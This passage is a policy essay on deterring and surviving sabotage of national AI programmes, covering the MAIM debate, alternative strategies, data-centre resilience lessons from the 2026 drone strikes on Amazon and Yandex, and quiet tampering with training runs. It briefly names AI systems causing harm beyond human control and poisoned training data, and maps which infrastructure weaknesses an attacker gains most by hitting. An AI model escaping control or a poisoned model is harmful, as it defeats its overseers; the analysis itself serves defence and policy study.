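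Mazarr also doubts that the threat could be carried out, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a victim could rebuild its data centres, move training elsewhere, or spread it across many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier AI currently needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in very large buildings, that security at most laboratories is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They argue that defending all of this soon would take enough effort to make the defender less competitive.

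Mazarr counts as targets everything a country would need to rebuild its AI industry, while Hendrycks and Khoja count only the few sites that can support a frontier project today. Hendrycks and Khoja's answer is convincing for a country with two such sites but less so for one with twenty, and a defender can reduce the weakness they describe.

The threat of sabotage might also fail because the victim could respond with something worse. Wildeford and Delaney point to the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar American warnings as evidence that a threat can deter without a precise threshold, since nobody has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack. But if vague nuclear threats protect the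 grid, they may also protect data centres by deterring the sabotage on which MAIM depends.

Mutual vulnerability also requires each side to have something to lose. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. Threatening to sabotage that country's own AI would do little to restrain it. If a middle power has a valuable programme but cannot disable a superpower's, it gains nothing by staying vulnerable unless an ally will threaten to do so on its behalf.

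### Whether rivals can see what they are meant to stop

Under MAIM, each state is supposed to act when a rival comes dangerously close to superintelligence, so it must be able to tell when that happens. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) gives four reasons to doubt that it can. Chips, data centres and computing power are easiest to observe, but progress may come from new algorithms or more efficient use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. Progress may also come in bursts too rapid for intelligence agencies to follow, and it may be scattered across many laboratories and sites. Finally, spying to monitor a rival's progress looks much like spying to steal its technology, so monitoring can provoke the conflict it is supposed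 to prevent.

Arnold describes two kinds of error. A state might miss a real breakthrough and respond too late. It might also see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and order sabotage.

False alarms can outnumber true ones even when intelligence is good. Suppose the chance that a rival makes a real bid for dominance in a given year is 5 per cent. Intelligence agencies detect 90 per cent of real bids, and raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. Then

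chance that an alarm is real = (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

About two alarms in three are false. If inspections cut the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent, about 83 per cent of alarms would be real.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They add that MAIM at least proposes inspections and continuing talks. The inspections would help, as the calculation suggests, but a state could agree to them without adopting a doctrine of sabotage. A doctrine that calls for action on an alarm also makes each false alarm more dangerous. A government confident that its programme and armed forces could survive a surprise can wait for better information.

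A related dispute concerns red lines, the thresholds that would trigger sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI has no equivalent of a nuclear launch. If a country advances in small steps, its rival may never find one that justifies an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as a red line and argue that deterrence does not require a precise one. States can begin with a vague threshold and clarify it through discussion, much as courts apply the word "reasonable". They concede that a threshold as empty as "AGI" would not work. However, their definition of a recursion requires AI research to be fully autonomous, so a laboratory could stay just outside it by keeping a few human supervisors with little influence.

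David Abecassis objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months to years by most projections. Much of the case for MAIM depends on this estimate, because the threat works best when AI improves fast enough for a lead to become decisive but slowly enough for a rival to notice and interfere.

### What made nuclear deterrence stable

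Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that supported mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff on which MAIM is modelled. A nuclear attack crosses an obvious line, and the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. Enough weapons survive to retaliate, and retaliation is very likely to succeed. Governments rarely lose control of their weapons. Both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney judge that AI lacks four of these conditions: a clear line, visibility, attribution and mutual understanding. They are unsure about the other three.

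Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison uses the wrong standard, because MAIM relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation. In their view, a state that expects sabotage has reason to hold back whether or not it could identify the saboteur. This answers the point about attribution insofar as states are deterred by the fear of losing a project. But they also want states to communicate rising alarm through gradually more serious interference. The target will miss that signal if a spoiled training run looks like an engineering fault, and if it detects sabotage but can't identify the saboteur, it may conclude that the wrong country is alarmed.

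Mazarr argues that MAIM is dangerous because it relies on pre-emption. The Cold War was stable because neither superpower could disarm the other by striking first. A policy of striking first whenever a rival's AI looks threatening reverses this. Mazarr, Rehman and Mueller fear that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, ready to act on ambiguous evidence. Mazarr adds that a country that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could prevent the attack, so each side would be under pressure to move early.

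Rehman and colleagues also call MAIM "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this confuses self-defence with aggression, since the state seeking total dominance is the one trying to coerce others. Wildeford and Delaney note that governments today regard AI training as a normal activity and missile strikes on data centres as far outside accepted norms. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials grasp the stakes, and observe that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also reject the suggestion that governments lack the foresight to act, because intelligence and cyber agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. But preparing an attack is much easier to approve than carrying it out, and a norm that will develop later cannot prevent a misunderstanding now.

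### Resilient Equilibrium

In February 2026 Mazarr proposed an alternative he calls Resilient Equilibrium. He expects superintelligence to emerge from many small steps, unevenly across fields, with no single moment when one country could impose its will on the others. Discoveries still have to be validated, and factories have to make the resulting products. In his view the greater danger is a growing series of separate threats, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen or an AI system causing harm outside human control. Destroying a rival's data centres would do little about these.

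The first of the strategy's four elements is restraint and reassurance. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress, and would work together on dangers that both fear, such as AI-assisted biological terrorism. The United States would also use its new AI capabilities with restraint, so that others did not expect it to subjugate them.

Mazarr combines this with intelligence and awareness, which include early warning of misuse or loss of control, the ability to attribute attacks, and the best possible knowledge of foreign AI programmes. A third element is continued investment in AI, so that the country does not fall decisively behind and become desperate.

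The central measure is resilience, which for the AI programme means concealing and dispersing important parts, defending them actively, hardening targets and adding redundancy. Mazarr extends the idea to the whole of society, including stronger cybersecurity, training for the public, disaster recovery, and preparation for running essential services in a degraded state.

Mazarr presents the strategy as tentative, and some of its parts conflict. Concealing facilities makes them harder to attack but weakens the transparency that the first element needs. A government might reduce this conflict by disclosing what its large sites are for while hiding where it keeps backups and how it would restore them. The promise not to attack is most likely to fail if one country suddenly appears close to an overwhelming lead, which is when the promise matters most. Mazarr acknowledges that a single clear threshold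 could change how leaders see the race. Resilience would still be useful then, because it does not depend on the rival keeping its word.

### AGI Rideout

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a second alternative in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, which RAND published in April. They argue that the United States should prepare to get through the transition to AGI without disaster, whatever course it takes. Their strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down. It calls for making the AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities as they appear. They hope this will deter conflict, avoid disrupting American progress and leave future leaders with as many options as possible.

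The second part distinguishes Rideout from a plan that only protects data centres. If a rival reached AGI first, an intact American programme would not stop the rival from using new weapons before the United States caught up. The ability to devise countermeasures quickly would make the rival's lead less valuable, which would reduce the pressure on Washington to attack before the rival gained it.

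The *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned blog review, describes the specific measures second-hand. According to the review, Frelinger and Mueller propose hardening, dispersing and duplicating infrastructure, protecting key staff, and adapting the defence industry. They would create a Strategic AI Response Agency to speed up countermeasures and a National Intelligence Center for AI to watch for dangerous military applications. The Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office would help with coordination.

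The review praises the diagnosis more than the plan. It points out that Frelinger and Mueller criticise MAIM for assuming that states can tell when a rival is nearing AGI, yet rely on an intelligence centre to spot destabilising uses of AI in time. The second task may be easier, because a new weapon usually has to go through tests, production and training, all of which leave traces, while a new algorithm may leave none. The difference is small for a purely digital weapon, though.

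The review also identifies several questions for further research. Officials need to know which capabilities count as AGI for this purpose, what signs would show that the transition had begun, whether a new agency would respond faster or merely add bureaucracy, and whether private companies would cooperate. The review challenges the claim that the strategy would be relatively cheap. The most serious question is whether a country can get through a transition in which AI improves itself so quickly that the leader keeps pulling further ahead, because the country's programme might then survive every attack and still become irrelevant.

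Frelinger and Mueller's proposal overlaps heavily with Mazarr's, but the overlap is weaker evidence than it may seem because Mueller and Mazarr both worked on the commentary that criticised MAIM, and all three publications come from RAND. Neither strategy has been tested against an actual attempt to sabotage a national AI programme.

### The equivalent of a second-strike force

A country has a secure second-strike force if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack to inflict unacceptable damage in return. Ballistic-missile submarines are the standard example. The fraction that survives can be small. If a country has 200 warheads and loses 90 per cent of them, the remaining 20 can still destroy an enemy's largest cities, so a sensible enemy won't attack.

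A development programme does not work like this. A surviving tenth of its chips cannot threaten anyone with destruction, and a training run that needed three more months would now need thirty. If a programme keeps a share *s* of its capacity after an attack, and regains the rest all at once after *R* months, then

delay = (1 − s) × R

as long as its checkpoints survive and the remaining work outlasts the repairs. A programme that keeps 10 per cent and needs a year to rebuild loses 10.8 months, while one that keeps 60 per cent and rebuilds in four months loses 1.6. In the earlier worked example, the attacker broke even at a delay of about 8.3 months. A programme that takes a year to rebuild would have to keep roughly 31 per cent of its capacity to stay below that figure.

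The closest equivalent of the submarine is therefore the ability to restart: clean copies of the weights and code, staff who know how to use them, and enough protected computing power to continue. Saved weights let the country run its existing model, but it needs spare computing power to catch up with a rival that is still training. Idle chips also lose value as better ones appear, unlike a submarine, which can wait on patrol for years.

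A country whose AI programme is attacked can retaliate without relying on that programme. Mazarr wants the victim to keep a wide range of ways to respond, so that no attacker expects to escape the consequences. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that states can protect conventional missiles as they protect nuclear ones, using submarines, mobile launchers and aircraft. A state could use these forces to retaliate for an attack on its data centres even if its AI programme had been destroyed. It could also sabotage the attacker's programme in return, since its ability to do so need not depend on its own data centres. This would cancel much of the attacker's gain, but only if the victim noticed the original sabotage and identified who was responsible.

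If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons will go on protecting their owners, the survival of an AI programme is less urgent for a nuclear power. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues instead that nuclear weapons probably only give their owners time to build more resilient retaliatory forces, and that a state without a comparable AI base will not build them fast enough. If so, a nuclear power that wants to remain secure must eventually protect its AI programme as well as its nuclear forces.

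The analogy also fails because a surviving submarine preserves the existing balance, while a surviving AI programme continues towards the capability that frightened the rival in the first place. The submarine can punish an attack but cannot by itself disarm the enemy. Securing the AI programme may therefore reassure the defender but alarm everyone else, because it protects that continued progress.

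### When protection looks like preparation for a breakout

International relations scholars call this problem the security dilemma. When one state takes steps to make itself safer, others cannot tell whether its purpose is defensive, and their responses leave everyone less safe. A buried data centre with its own power supply would protect an ordinary research programme from sabotage, but it would also suit a government planning a breakout, a rapid and secret push to decisive superiority. The *Analytical Evaluation Report* warns that China might see American hardening as preparation for a breakout, even if the United States intended only to survive an attack.

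How alarming a defence appears depends on how many peaceful states would build it too. Suppose a rival initially sees a 20 per cent chance that a government is planning a breakout, and assumes that such a government would harden its sites with probability 0.9. If only one peaceful government in ten would do the same, the sight of hardening raises the rival's estimate sharply:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

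If eight in ten peaceful governments harden their sites, the estimate rises only to about 22 per cent. Routine protection, applied openly to data centres as it is to power stations and banks, therefore reveals little about intentions. But if states had an understanding not to fortify their sites, as Hendrycks and colleagues want, most peaceful states would comply, and any state that didn't would look like a threat.

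Some measures are also more clearly defensive than others. Spare electrical equipment, tested backups and checks against tampering help a programme return to where it was before an attack, without hiding its purpose or making it advance faster. Large secret training sites do both, so a rival has better reason to fear them. A defender can get much of the benefit of resilience from the less threatening measures and conceal only its backups, which do not contribute to a breakout until someone uses them.

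Assurances have to deal with what remains. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that arms control is difficult here because civilian and military AI are often technically identical, so verifying a limit would require intrusive access to military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example through distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from valuable markets. Such a scheme might show that a hardened data centre was not running a weapons project, but it would reveal less about a civilian project to build superintelligence.

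Hendrycks and Khoja think instead that governments will not bother with verification unless the threat of sabotage gives them a reason to. But inspectors who learn what a data centre does may also learn how to disable it. Admitting them is a serious risk for a country whose programme depends on one fragile site, and a much smaller one for a country that can recover quickly. Resilience can therefore make transparency easier to accept, although concealment has the opposite effect.

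A promise not to sabotage a rival's programme is especially hard to verify, because a laboratory with a disappointing model might suspect the other side even if its own engineers were at fault. Mazarr accepts that Washington and Beijing trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, and treats promises as a base for further measures. They may still be worth making because the other side may not want to attack. Mueller suggests in his chapter that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, learn from their work through espionage and then apply the technology better. Sabotage would undermine that plan, and a credible American promise of restraint would give China's leaders one less reason to reconsider it.

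## Keeping physical infrastructure running after an attack

A programme that can recover within a few months gives a rival little reason to attack it. But chips destroyed in a fire, a wrecked substation and a lost backup take different amounts of time to replace, and some of these losses stop much more of the programme than others. A defender with a limited budget should first work out which losses would set the programme back most, then decide what to protect.

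### Finding the critical parts

Engineers can start by listing what a training job needs to run: chips, buildings, electricity, cooling, network links, control software and people who can repair them. They then list what each of those needs. A cooling pump needs a motor, for example, and the firm that makes the motor may supply every site in the country. For each dependency, they estimate the share of capacity the programme would lose without it and the recovery time in months, then multiply the two to get the loss, as in the earlier formula for delay.

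A hypothetical programme has four sites. Site A has 40 per cent of the computing power, B has 30, C has 20 and D has 10. Sites A and B share a substation, C has its own, and D generates its own power. One firm supplies the software that controls the cooling at all four. A new high-voltage transformer takes a year to arrive.

| What the attacker disables | Capacity lost | Recovery time | Loss, in months of full capacity |
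|---|---|---|---|
| Substation for sites A and B | 70% | 12 months | 8.4 |
| Buildings and chips at site A | 40% | 10 months | 4.0 |
| Substation for site C | 20% | 12 months | 2.4 |
| Cooling software at all four sites | 100% | 2 months | 2.0 |

The shared substation is the worst weakness, even though it contains no chips. Looking only at capacity would put the cooling software first, and looking only at recovery time would rank the two substations equally. The shared substation's loss of 8.4 months is slightly above the break-even delay of about 8.3 months in the earlier worked example, so one successful strike there would make the attack worthwhile for the attacker.

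Now suppose the programme buys a spare transformer that engineers can install in two months. The loss falls to 1.4 at the shared substation, or to 0.4 at site C. But the spare can go to only one of them. If the attacker disables both substations and the spare goes to the larger one,

loss = 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 3.8

which is more than twice the 1.8 that the two separate figures add up to. If the spare belongs to the owner of site C, who naturally uses it there, the loss is 8.8. A good map therefore covers attacks on several parts at once, and the companies involved need to agree beforehand who gets a scarce part.

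The formula treats a complete stop for two months as equal to losing a fifth of capacity for ten months. The two may have very different effects on a large training run that needs most of a site's chips together, so engineers should flag any loss that leaves too little capacity in one place for such a run. Recovery times are the hardest figures to estimate, as Amazon found in 2026.

### The size of real targets

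Clancy and Naugle, who modelled national AI capacity at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, list eleven large AI sites using figures from the research organisation Epoch AI. Project Rainier in Indiana, which Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic, draws about 751 megawatts and has the computing power of roughly 472,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle and OpenAI are developing, draws about 295 megawatts and has the computing power of 255,000 H100s. Abilene thus has more than half of Rainier's computing power on about two-fifths of its electricity, so a defender who measured sites by megawatts alone would underrate it.

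Computing power is also concentrated. Rainier, Meta's Prometheus site and Microsoft's site in Fayetteville, Georgia, together have about half the total for the ten American sites on the list. Prometheus and a Google site, both in New Albany, Ohio, together have a quarter. The list does not show whether these two sites rely on the same power lines, but a dependency map should.

Clancy and Naugle also estimate how much water the sites need for cooling. At the average rate they assume, Rainier would use about 458,000 litres an hour, or 11 million litres a day. An on-site tank could cover a short interruption in supply, but could hardly cover one lasting a month.

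These figures describe sites that are still growing, and Clancy and Naugle expect them to go out of date quickly. Their model leaves out poisoned training data, tampering in the chip supply chain, efficiency improvements, and the water used to generate the electricity. It also gives no recovery times, so it can be used to fill in the first column of a dependency map but not the second.

### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

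On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their attack on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone struck close to a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, interrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune (2026).

Amazon divides its cloud in each country into availability zones, each with one or more data centres, so that one failure should not disable every zone. The attack badly damaged two of the three zones in the UAE (heise online's *Two AWS data centers directly hit by drones*). At first Amazon expected to need several hours to reconnect the first zone once it had permission to switch the power back on. It soon raised this estimate to at least a day, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. By the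 end of April it expected recovery to take several months (Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026)). In late October, almost eight months after the strikes, EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that Amazon still had not restored service in Bahrain or in parts of the UAE.

On 15 September Amazon said it could not recover data held only in one of the UAE zones, and that it was still working on the other two. The outage was worse in Bahrain, where the March strike damaged one zone and further disruption in April disabled a second and took the whole region offline. Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, quotes Amazon as saying that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed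 to withstand". The company had exhausted every option for recovering data that customers had not already moved.

Designs of this kind work well against accidents because accidents at separate sites are mostly unrelated. If each of two zones has a 5 per cent chance of failing in a year, the chance of losing both is 0.25 per cent. But if an enemy who has hit one zone has an even chance of hitting the other, the chance of losing both is 2.5 per cent, ten times higher. In Bahrain the few weeks between the two failures still helped, because Amazon used them to urge customers to leave, and most did.

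Customers recovered much better than the sites did. Mint quotes Amazon as saying that most could resume work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Yet *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal by Hindustan Times, reported more than 130 services still disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain in September, with only five restored in each. Amazon had listed 37 disrupted services in the UAE in April. The two counts may not cover the same things, so they are a poor guide to how much capacity had returned.

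The Gulf strikes hit ordinary cloud facilities, so they show that a well-prepared customer can move its work off a damaged site, but not that a large training programme could. A bank can move its records to a data centre in Europe within weeks, whereas an AI developer that lost a site like Abilene would have to find the equivalent of 255,000 idle H100 chips elsewhere.

### Yandex's data centres in Russia

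Seven months later Ukrainian drones struck three data centres in four days, all belonging to Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, called the attacks a response to Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. A fire on 8 October shut down the site at Sasovo, and an attack the next day took part of the Kaluga site offline. On 11 October Yandex suspended operations at Vladimir. It told cloud customers that what remained was unstable and that they should use any other recovery plans they had, according to Cybernews' *Drone attack takes another Yandex data center offline* (2026).

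The Vladimir attack disrupted more than 80 services. The Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia* puts the site at 40 to 50 megawatts, less than a tenth of Rainier. That figure is a rough estimate from Ukrainian reporting, but it is enough to show that a site far smaller than the largest AI campuses can matter to a whole country.

Yandex announced on 30 October that all its services were working again, at least in their main functions (*После атак на дата-центры «Яндекс» восстановил все сервисы* (2026)). It described the recovery in a broadcast on 2 December, which the business newspaper Vedomosti summarised (*«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026)). Yandex restored payments first, then credit products and transaction histories. Engineers opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, a job that normally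 takes months. They recovered more than 97 per cent of cloud customers' data, and customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost no data.

Yandex's file-storage service kept copies of each file at different sites and could deliver a file as long as one copy was reachable. Even so, engineers spent weeks rebuilding racks of drives and reassembling damaged files. By the end of November they had restored access to 99.99 per cent of the data, and Yandex had confirmed no case in which every copy of a file was lost. These figures come from Yandex, which has an interest in reassuring its customers.

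Much less is known about its AI hardware. Sasovo housed two of the three supercomputers that Yandex used to develop its AI models, and Cybernews reported that it was unclear whether the fire had damaged them. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026), based on an investigation by the outlet T-invariant, claims that all three are out of action. According to this account, the sites were cooled with outside air, which carried soot into the servers and caused short circuits. Cleaning them could take half a year, and replacing their Nvidia A100 chips could take years because of sanctions. This explanation of the damage is plausible, but a Ukrainian outlet has reason to stress the damage, and Vedomosti's summary of the December broadcast gives no recovery time for the supercomputers.

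Yandex restored its services faster than Amazon did, but Amazon had less need to rebuild quickly because it could send customers to its regions on other continents. Yandex had to find data centre space inside Russia, and the digital ministry helped. Both cases show that users can regain a service long before the owner regains the lost machines. Losing the machines matters more for an AI programme, because training needs their computing capacity.

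### Siting, concealment and dispersal

A site is safer if it is out of range of cheap weapons, away from military targets and on a different power grid from its backup sites. Stargate UAE, the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus, is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was attacked during the war. Cloud providers often accept such risks to be close to business customers. Training sites have more choice of location because they don't have to respond to users immediately, but they still need a great deal of power and fast network links.

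Some owners also hide their sites. In The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026), an Oracle executive said the company was reluctant to disclose where all its Gulf data centres are. Yandex removed its own data centres from its maps after the attacks. Concealment may delay an enemy with few other sources, but owners cannot rely on it for a large site. In April Iran released a video with a map that it said showed where Stargate UAE was under construction. The location had not been public, and two people familiar with the matter later confirmed it to Reuters.

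Dispersal limits the damage one attack can do. If a programme spreads its computing power equally over five sites, a strike that disables one site removes only a fifth of it. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report from September, says the UAE will probably replace most of the single campus with a network of data centres around the country. The change was not final, and G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was going ahead as planned.

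Spreading a single training run over several sites reduces the useful output of the same hardware, as Clubic's *Guerre en Iran* points out. A programme can avoid much of this loss by giving each site a complete project of its own. An attack may then stop one project while the others continue, but no training run can be larger than the largest site can support.

Dispersal also fails if the enemy can reach every site, as Yandex found within four days. Centrum.cz's *Drony ochromily ruský Google Yandex, lidé přestali vidět peníze na účtech* (2026), a less reliable source, reports that Yandex's whole cloud ran on four data centres and that the company planned to put new capacity near the one at Vladimir. Dispersal does not remove the risk from a shared supplier either, such as the cooling firm in the invented programme.

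### Hardening, burial and air defence

Thick walls and blast-resistant concrete protect chips from fragments and nearby explosions, but transformers, generators and cooling units usually stand outside, where they are easier to damage. A data centre can't run for long without this equipment. After the October strikes, some Russian operators began strengthening the protection around it, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026).

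Fire and smoke can spread damage well beyond the point of impact. Walls that divide a building into fire compartments limit this spread, and drains carry firefighting water away from the racks. If the account of soot at Yandex is right, air intakes also need shutters and filters. Closing the shutters stops the cooling, so the machines behind them must be able to save their work and switch off within minutes.

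Burial protects a site against most drones and many missiles. Reuters reports that data centres already operate in disused mines, bunkers and caves in the United States, China and Europe. Emirati officials are considering putting facilities with military and other sensitive data inside the mountains in the north and north-east of the country. A large training site would be slow to build underground and difficult to cool, as critics of fortification point out. Its power lines, cooling outlets and entrances would remain at the surface, where an attacker who cannot reach the chips may attack them instead. The strike on Iran's Fordow plant also showed that the strongest adversary can reach even a site inside a mountain.

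Air defence tries to stop the weapon before it arrives. Its weakness is that a single drone can start a fire. If a defence stops 95 per cent of drones and 20 approach one site, then

chance that at least one gets through = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Stopping 99 per cent would reduce this to 18 per cent. Russia's defence ministry claimed to have shot down 479 drones over 16 regions on the night of the Vladimir attack, but the data centre still burned. Shooting down a drone over a site may also cause damage. Clancy and Naugle attribute the damage in Bahrain to debris from a downed drone, although Amazon reported a drone strike nearby.

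The revised Emirati plans include interceptors and electronic jamming. Jamming can cut a drone's radio link or confuse its satellite navigation, but it does little against a drone that needs neither. The armed forces usually decide where interceptors go, and in a war they may prefer to defend cities or air bases. An AI company therefore needs to know whether its sites are on the military's list of places to defend, and should plan for some attacks to succeed.

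### Power, cooling and their controls

The attack on Vladimir damaged local substations and cut electricity in parts of the city. Utility crews restored about 80 per cent of the supply to the affected areas the same morning, far sooner than Yandex restored the data centre. Grid operators are used to routing power around a fault. A large AI site has fewer alternatives, since few substations can provide hundreds of megawatts.

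A second grid connection helps if it comes from another substation by another route. On-site generators help if they have fuel and stand far enough from the building to survive a strike on it. Full backup for a site like Rainier would amount to a large power station. A cheaper system can keep the management and storage machines running and power the accelerators just long enough to save their work, so that a training run stops but keeps its progress. Separate cooling circuits for separate halls prevent one broken pipe from stopping the whole site, and stored water can provide cooling for the time it takes to shut down safely.

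An attacker may also reach power and cooling through their control systems, as Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* notes. The usual defence is to isolate the control network from office computers and the internet, and to send its readings out over a one-way link. Operators can then monitor the plant from elsewhere but must be on site to change its settings.

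Control systems are hard to keep isolated from outside networks, because equipment makers want remote access for repairs and software updates have to come from outside. Some thermometers, flow gauges and emergency cut-offs should therefore work without the main controllers, in case an intruder falsifies the readings as Stuxnet did. Staff should also practise running the cooling by hand. If the same supplier's software controls every site, testing an update at one site first can prevent a simultaneous failure at all of them.

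### Spare parts and off-site backups

Replacement equipment for Yandex could take up to six months to arrive, according to a Russian industry source whom The Insider cites at second hand. Other companies in the market expected that nobody could obtain large numbers of servers before the end of 2026. Sanctions make Russia's position unusual, but after a large attack in any country, companies would all be trying to buy the same parts, and a rival might time its attack to coincide with a shortage.

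Transformers, switchgear, pumps and network equipment are better to stockpile than chips because they stay useful for longer. Spares have to fit more than one site, which favours common designs, and they have to be stored away from the equipment they would replace. But a flaw in a common design can affect every site, so a programme may do best to standardise its transformers and pumps while using more than one supplier for its control software.

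Backups were the most effective protection in 2026. Yandex customers who had them kept their data, and Amazon customers with copies elsewhere resumed work. Several copies in one region gave much less protection. Yandex now advises customers to keep at least one copy separately. An AI programme needs to copy its weights, recent checkpoints, code and prepared training data. It also needs to copy its network settings and access keys, because the rest may be useless without them.

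A backup fails if nobody can restore it in time, so engineers should regularly rebuild a working system from the copies and record how long it takes. It also fails if there is no hardware to run it on. Recovery is much faster when buildings and power are already available, as they were when Yandex opened a new zone in 13 days.

The safest place for a copy may be abroad. Ukrainian providers have used servers in the European Union, according to Mint, whereas Russia's rules on keeping data inside the country limit that option for companies there. The UAE also has strict rules, but it let some organisations move their data out while Amazon worked on repairs. Oracle's customers in the Gulf have begun to ask about a "digital embassy", which allows a system to move to another country but remain under its home state's laws. This could suit government records, but it would be less suitable for the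 weights of a leading AI model, since the host could come under pressure to hand them over or might be tempted to copy them.

### Plans with police and fire services

When the first Amazon site in the UAE caught fire, the fire department shut off both the mains supply and the generators. This was the right decision, because water on live high-voltage equipment can kill people. Amazon then had to wait for permission to turn the power back on, so no amount of backup generation could have kept the building running.

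An agreement between the company and the emergency services before an attack can shorten the outage. The fire service needs plans of the building, the location of batteries and fuel, and switches that cut power to one hall without affecting the others. The company needs to know who can declare the site safe and what that person will want to inspect. Police need a list of engineers to let through the cordon, and someone has to check for unexploded weapons before repairs start. A joint exercise would show whether the people on duty at night know these arrangements.

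Such plans may fail in a large attack, when fire crews are needed at homes and hospitals. Repairs also have to stop if another strike seems likely. Companies can keep their own trained fire teams on site and prepare to work with fewer resources. Vedomosti describes how Yandex's taxi drivers took orders by telephone and received addresses by text message during the disruption. The company has since planned three ways of operating, depending on which resources it has left. In the most restricted, it concentrates on finding a driver and passing on the order.

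An AI programme could draw up a similar order of priority. It might first save the current training run, then restore the tools its researchers use, and leave less important experiments until last. Without such a list, repairs will wait while each team argues for its own work.

### What governments have done

The UAE has so far concentrated on site design, with plans for dispersal, burial, air defence, and spare power and cooling. It has an advantage because most of its 5 gigawatts have not yet been built. Countries whose largest sites are already running, such as the United States, would have to add protection to buildings designed for peacetime. Mint notes that existing physical security standards mainly address intruders rather than attacks from the air.

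China's approach is harder to judge. The only Chinese site on Clancy and Naugle's list is Alibaba's 474-megawatt data centre at Zhangbei, in Hebei province. Others are probably missing because outsiders have limited information about them, so the list can't show whether China's computing power is more or less concentrated than America's.

Russia has relied more on orders to owners. In August, according to Centrum.cz, President Putin gave the state the power to take control of critical infrastructure that it considers badly protected against drones. Taking control of a site does not put its servers out of range, and drones reached Yandex two months later. On 2 November Putin signed a decree that requires all commercial data-centre operators to reserve 10 per cent of their capacity for an approved list of online services that must keep working during attacks or internet shutdowns.

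A reserve of this size can absorb only a modest loss. If a strike removed a fifth of the country's capacity, the surviving operators' reserve would equal 8 per cent of the original total, or two-fifths of what was lost. Payments, communications and government services would have a strong claim on that reserve, probably leaving none for a training run. Officials might also take over some of the AI programme's chips to keep essential services going. A programme that expects to keep training through an attack therefore needs its own spare capacity, or a promise from the government that it can keep whatever capacity survives.

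## Preventing and detecting hidden tampering with training and models

Amazon and Yandex knew at once that drones had hit their data centres. A laboratory whose training run someone has quietly spoiled doesn't know that it has anything to repair. It goes on paying for chips and electricity, and whatever it builds on the damaged model may inherit the damage. If the tampering goes unnoticed for *u* months, diagnosis takes *i* months and restoring a clean copy takes *r* months, then

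delay = u + i + r

because the laboratory has to repeat all the training it did after the tampering. With six months unnoticed, two months of diagnosis and a few days of restoration, the delay is a little over eight months, close to the 8.3 months at which the attacker broke even in the earlier worked example. Spare parts and backup power only shorten *r*. An outage also leaves no doubt that something has gone wrong, whereas engineers can argue for months about whether a disappointing model is a fault, a bad idea or an attack.

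### How Stuxnet passed for ordinary failure

Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz used thousands of centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the uranium suitable for reactors and weapons. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) explains that they were an obsolete design that Iran never managed to run reliably. Iran accepted constant breakage because it could make centrifuges faster than they broke, and it built a protection system that isolated a failing machine while the others kept running. Isolated machines appeared as grey dots on the control-room screens, and these were so normal that they are visible in official press photographs from 2008.

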